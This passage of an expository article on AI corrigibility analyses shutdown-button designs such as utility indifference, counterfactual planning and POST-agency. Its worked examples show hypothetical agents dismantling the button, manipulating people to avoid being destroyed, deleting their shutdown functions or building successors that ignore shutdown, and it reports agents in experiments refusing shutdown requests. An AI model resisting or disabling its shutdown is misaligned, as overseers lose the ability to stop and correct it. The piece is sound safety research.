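The repair also makes the agent plan for a situation that people will almost never face. A reliable button needs a very rare fault, so Christiano's warning that conditioning on tiny probabilities can produce strange beliefs applies here, even if the fault is unriggable. He considered another problem more serious. In his comment on Armstrong's post, he says that when a button that almost always works fails, people will probably panic and turn the machine off some other way, unless careful measures are in place.

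The agent will take this into account. Suppose that people cut the power when they find that the button doesn't work, which reduces the agent's reward from 10 to 2. Working is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while disabling the button is still worth 9 if nobody notices. So the agent disables the button, as it did when its reward after a press was 0.

In the die example, people whose button has failed try to destroy the AI with bombs. The AI prefers to prevent this, for example by manipulating them psychologically. The designers could tell everyone not to use bombs if the button fails, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic. People who had just decided to stop the AI would have to let it keep running.

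A random fault cannot solve this problem, because the agent can still influence how people react to the fault. Christiano recommends conditioning on events that are reasonably likely. If a button failed one time in ten, people might get used to the failures and agree in advance to accept them, but the button would be much less reliable for turning the agent off.

Even if people accept a failed press calmly, the agent may waste effort preparing for one. Suppose it can give up 1 point of normal work to make preparations worth 3 points if a press fails and nothing otherwise. With a 50 per cent chance of a press, it values the preparations at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and makes them. If a fault blocks one signal in a million, the real chance that they will be useful is one in two million. This problem also remains when the fault is unriggable, but it is less serious than the others. The agent loses some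 efficiency, and loses less if people rarely press the button.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a more recent method that does not need a rare fault, and so avoids the problems of conditioning on a tiny probability. The agent can freely reject any update to its goal. The designers reward each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent also rejected updates, whether or not it does, and they add a small constant bonus for accepting updates. The agent therefore accepts them, and it loses reward if it uses resources to prevent them. But the method still values actions as if no update will happen, so the agent would presumably overvalue a bet that paid out only if its goal stayed the same.

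## What acting in disbelief does and does not give a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when somebody presses the button, not try to prevent a press, not try to cause one, build other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button meets the last requirement almost by definition. Whether it meets the others depends partly on the reward its designers give it after a press.

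### Shutting down when told

A constant reward after the button is pressed gives an agent no reason to shut down. If the agent is certain that somebody has pressed the button, it is indifferent between stopping and carrying on. If it is slightly uncertain, it will carry on. Suppose it sees the signal but thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sensor is faulty and nobody pressed the button. Working would earn it 10 and shutting down 0 if nobody pressed the button, and both would earn the same constant if somebody did. The expected reward for working is therefore higher by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the agent ignores the button.

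The agent also makes no use of the information a button press could provide. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may end badly, and that many agents would therefore want to comply. An agent whose reward is constant after a press can draw the same conclusion, but any harm that follows the press does not affect its reward.

Designers can get around this by having the button cut the power, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Armstrong recommends combining indifference methods with such hardware, including confinement and emergency shutdown, because an indifferent agent does not try to undermine it.

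The alternative is to replace the constant with a utility that rewards shutting down, as utility indifference does. The agent then shuts down by choice, but somebody has to define what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

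### Preventing or causing a press

An agent with utility indifference will not give up any normal utility just to change the probability that its shutdown button is pressed. It may still arrange for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck, as in the infinite improbability drive. It may also get rid of the button for a much more ordinary reason.

Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 if it leaves the button in place and 10.1 if it takes the button apart and reuses the components. Because it plans as if nobody will press the button, it takes the button apart for the extra 0.1. If dismantling the button reduced its reward to 9.9, it would leave the button alone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes both possibilities for a simple version of utility indifference. The AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward even slightly, but it might just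 as realistically find a better use for the button's physical or computational resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, made the same objection in 2021. He said that some proposals for utility indifference amount to assigning zero probability to the button being pressed, so the AI will tend to redesign itself without the useless button.

Designers can make the button hard to reach, but that does not give the agent a reason to maintain it. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent leaves it broken. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers that they have failed. An agent that acts as if the button will not be pressed will do neither if doing so takes any effort away from its task.

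Thorstad's version of the problem does not forbid an agent from causing its button to be pressed, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. But effective disbelief doesn't give the agent a reason to encourage shutdown in such cases. An agent that discovers a dangerous fault in itself has no reason to spend effort hiding it from its operators or reporting it to them.

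### Successors and the normal goal

The agent shows the same neglect in anything it builds. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that writes the software for the machinery on a construction site. It can make the software stop the machinery when somebody presses the button, or save a little time by leaving that feature out.

Suppose the time saved is worth 0.1, and the shutdown utility is −1,000 if machinery keeps running after a press. The table includes the correction that utility indifference adds after a press, calculated by subtracting the second row from the first.

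| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 10 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 10 | 1,010.1 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.1 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the loss of 1,000, so the agent chooses the machinery that keeps running. Theorem 6 of *Corrigibility* shows that the agent will do this no matter how little time this choice saves or how bad the result would be after a press.

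The reference article *Utility indifference* applies this argument, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, to an AI that can rewrite its own code. Deleting the shutdown function would be disastrous if somebody pressed the button, but the correction grows to offset the disaster, so the AI will not keep the function. The designers could make the AI ignore future changes in the correction, but it would then disapprove of its own future versions because they would use different corrections.

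Armstrong was cautious about self-improvement from the start. In 2010, he described his correction as a filter on the AI's utility function. He expected an AI with a filtered utility function to replace it only with another filtered one, unless the AI had a special reason to drop the filter, such as another agent threatening to blow up AIs that used it. But he warned that this was not automatically true. The AI might also keep the filter but make it pointless, for example by placing a higher value on defecting in worlds where the random event never takes place.

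Carey and Everitt give conditions under which utility indifference produces a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. The plans the agent ranks best, assuming no such instruction will come, must also keep the human vigilant and able to shut down both the agent and any agents it has built. The agent must treat every instruction as possible, and caution must not lower its utility. The construction example fails the last condition because software that stops the machinery lowers the agent's utility by 0.1.

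Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that pursues its normal goal as if nobody will press the button always prefers 10.1 to 10, so it cannot also give up value to keep its successors obedient. They ask how much value an agent should be willing to give up for this. They reject setting no limit, because the agent might then use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

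Armstrong's causal counterfactual is a different compromise. It rewards the agent only after one of two rare random events. If the events are equally likely, the agent gives equal weight to a press and no press. Machinery that stops is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and machinery that keeps running is worth 0.5 × 10.1 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −494.95, so the agent writes the safer software. But it also divides its efforts equally between the two cases when it knows that one is far more likely. Armstrong calls this a slight flaw.

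### Moving to a new goal

Seamless transition deals directly with the lack of a goal after the event, because it gives the agent a second reward to pursue.

Suppose a machine should make paperclips until noon and then tidy the workshop. If its designers simply switch its reward at noon, it will ignore any paperclips it could have made in the afternoon, and may use part of the morning to get ready for tidying. The third version of Armstrong's paper prevents this with a corrective reward, which the agent receives at the moment of the change:

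C = V*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R')

V*(R) is the most the machine could still have expected from paperclips if its goal had stayed the same. V(R') is what it now expects from tidying, and ε is a small number the designers choose. The machine calculates V*(R) from the history it has actually reached, so changing goals after bad luck does not give it the value it would have expected after good luck.

With this correction, the machine values a morning's plan at the paperclips it makes by noon, plus the paperclips it could have made afterwards, plus ε times its reward for tidying. Here are three plans it might consider:

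| Plan | Paperclips by noon | Possible afterwards | Reward for tidying | Value if ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 40 | 60 | 2 | 100 | 100.2 | 101 |
| Prepare to tidy | 38 | 60 | 8 | 98 | 98.8 | 102 |
| Make paperclips and delete the tidying program | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If ε is 0, the machine spends the morning exactly as a dedicated paperclip maker would, but it has no reason to keep or delete the tidying program. Armstrong warns that such an agent would have no reason not to delete itself and hand control to another agent that pursued only the original reward. If ε is 0.1, the machine makes paperclips and keeps the program. If ε is 0.5, it keeps the program but spends part of the morning preparing to tidy.

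Exact behaviour trades off against stability. For any particular pair of rewards, the agent behaves exactly as intended if ε is small enough (Armstrong's Theorem 14), but no positive ε works for every pair (Proposition 15). If a reward is too complex for people to understand, it may be hard to tell how small ε has to be.

Stability is also a limited guarantee, because Armstrong's definition compares only plans that are equally good for the original reward. If deleting the tidying program also freed enough memory to make another half a paperclip, the third plan would be worth 100.5, and the machine with ε = 0.1 would delete the program.

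Armstrong does not present any of these methods as a full solution. He hopes that later research will go beyond indifference to corrigibility, where the agent actively helps people to guide it. A commenter on the reference article argues that corrigibility should follow from some kind of intellectual humility, and that utility indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking it. But nobody yet knows how to specify that humility, while a designer can apply an indifference method without understanding the reward it modifies. The method is most useful when the agent also has nothing to gain from dismantling its power switch.

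### Planning in a false world, and ignoring how long a run lasts

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman puts the disbelief into the model the agent plans with. In the world this model describes, the agent's computer ignores the stop button and keeps choosing useful actions. The agent works out the best action in that world and takes the same action in the real one, where its software does obey the button. It therefore stops when told, and resisting the button gains it nothing in the world it plans for. Holtman acknowledges that such an agent is indifferent to what happens to its button, and he proposes further measures to address this.

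One objection is that a capable agent will eventually study itself and discover the stop mechanism. It could then remove it or build a copy of itself with a correct model. Holtman replies that designers can choose whether the agent plans with what it learns about itself. In his design, machine learning supplies only the model of the outside world, and the designers add a false description of the agent's computer. Yudkowsky doubts this sort of arrangement would last, because he expects an AI built around a falsehood to start acting on the truth as it becomes more intelligent.

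*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of the agent's run until it shuts down. Together with some other conditions, this restriction makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is.

Suppose an agent will earn 4 if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late. Blocking the button would reduce these rewards to 3 and 9 but make an early shutdown less likely. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because blocking it lowers the reward whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent that disbelieves in early shutdown makes the same choice, but only because blocking lowers the late reward. The two agents can differ over a precaution that raises the early reward from 4 to 6 and lowers the late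 one from 10 to 9.5. The disbelieving agent refuses it, while Thornley's agent may accept it because it still takes early shutdown into account when planning.

Thorstad objects that ignoring these probabilities can make an agent much less useful. He compares such an agent to a person who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

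His example comes from experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), where the training method penalises agents for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In one kind of test, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5, but it gets a perfect score for "usefulness" because Cullen and colleagues measure this against the best possible result for each length. Thorstad notes that they are aware that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

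### Formal results from 2025

More recent theory suggests that the difficulty comes from using a single reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of problems in which an agent can, among other things, switch itself off. Effective disbelief replaces one such reward with another, so this result applies to it too.

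The paper's remedy is to give the agent several rewards in order of priority. The agent consults its task reward only to choose between actions that do equally well on the safety rewards. Such an agent would not give up its button for an extra 0.1 of task reward, or even an extra million. But strict priority brings back the question of how much the agent should give up to protect its button, since an agent that puts the button before everything else might never stop checking it.

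*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences. Each of the robot's choices combines an ordinary action with a decision about whether to shut down, and the person's message includes whether they want it to. One condition is that preferences about shutting down and preferences about ordinary actions must be independent of each other. This setup gives the robot a reason to act on the person's instruction, which effective disbelief does not.

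### What training would require

Theorem 13 assumes an agent that already maximises a given reward. In reinforcement learning, a system instead learns from the rewards it receives over many episodes. To produce effective disbelief this way, designers would have to decide at random whether the event happens in each episode. Whenever it happened, they would give the system the same reward for the whole episode, whatever it had done. The system would then learn to do well in the episodes in which the event did not happen.

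Teaching a system to act in disbelief could take a lot of training. If the event happens in 99 per cent of episodes, just as 99 per cent of attendees go unchecked in the wristband example, only one episode in a hundred helps the system tell good behaviour from bad. The training also does not shape what the system does once it has seen the event. In practice, a neural network might carry on with whatever it learned to do in other episodes.

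Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with company profits is a small test of this approach, since their network learned only from erased episodes. But the experiment had no shutdown button, and the network had no way to plan around one.

Corrective rewards have also been adapted to simple learning systems. Armstrong describes work with Laurent Orseau on two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action. Q-learning updates an estimate by assuming that the best available action comes next, so interruptions do not affect what it learns. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

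The correction for Sarsa adds back the difference in estimated value between the action it would have taken and the action people force on it, scaled by the learning rate and the discount on future rewards. If the two values are 10 and 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 0.9, the correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 0.72. According to the reference article, these results cover only agents that cannot modify themselves or understand what being switched off would mean for their goals. Q-learning ignores interruptions because it has no way to represent them, but a more general intelligence could probably represent them.

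If people use the button, presses could be random during training but would depend on what the system did afterwards, so whether it would go on ignoring them depends on how its training generalises. Thorstad discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They find that most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models apply much of what they have learned to new situations. If he is right, a system might continue to ignore its button after training, but it might also continue to fail to look after it.

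Recent shutdown experiments do not settle this, because they test other things. Cullen and colleagues train agents to choose between trajectory lengths at random, not to disregard an event. Biyani and colleagues insert shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and measure whether the agents comply. One reason the agents give for not complying is that they put their task first.
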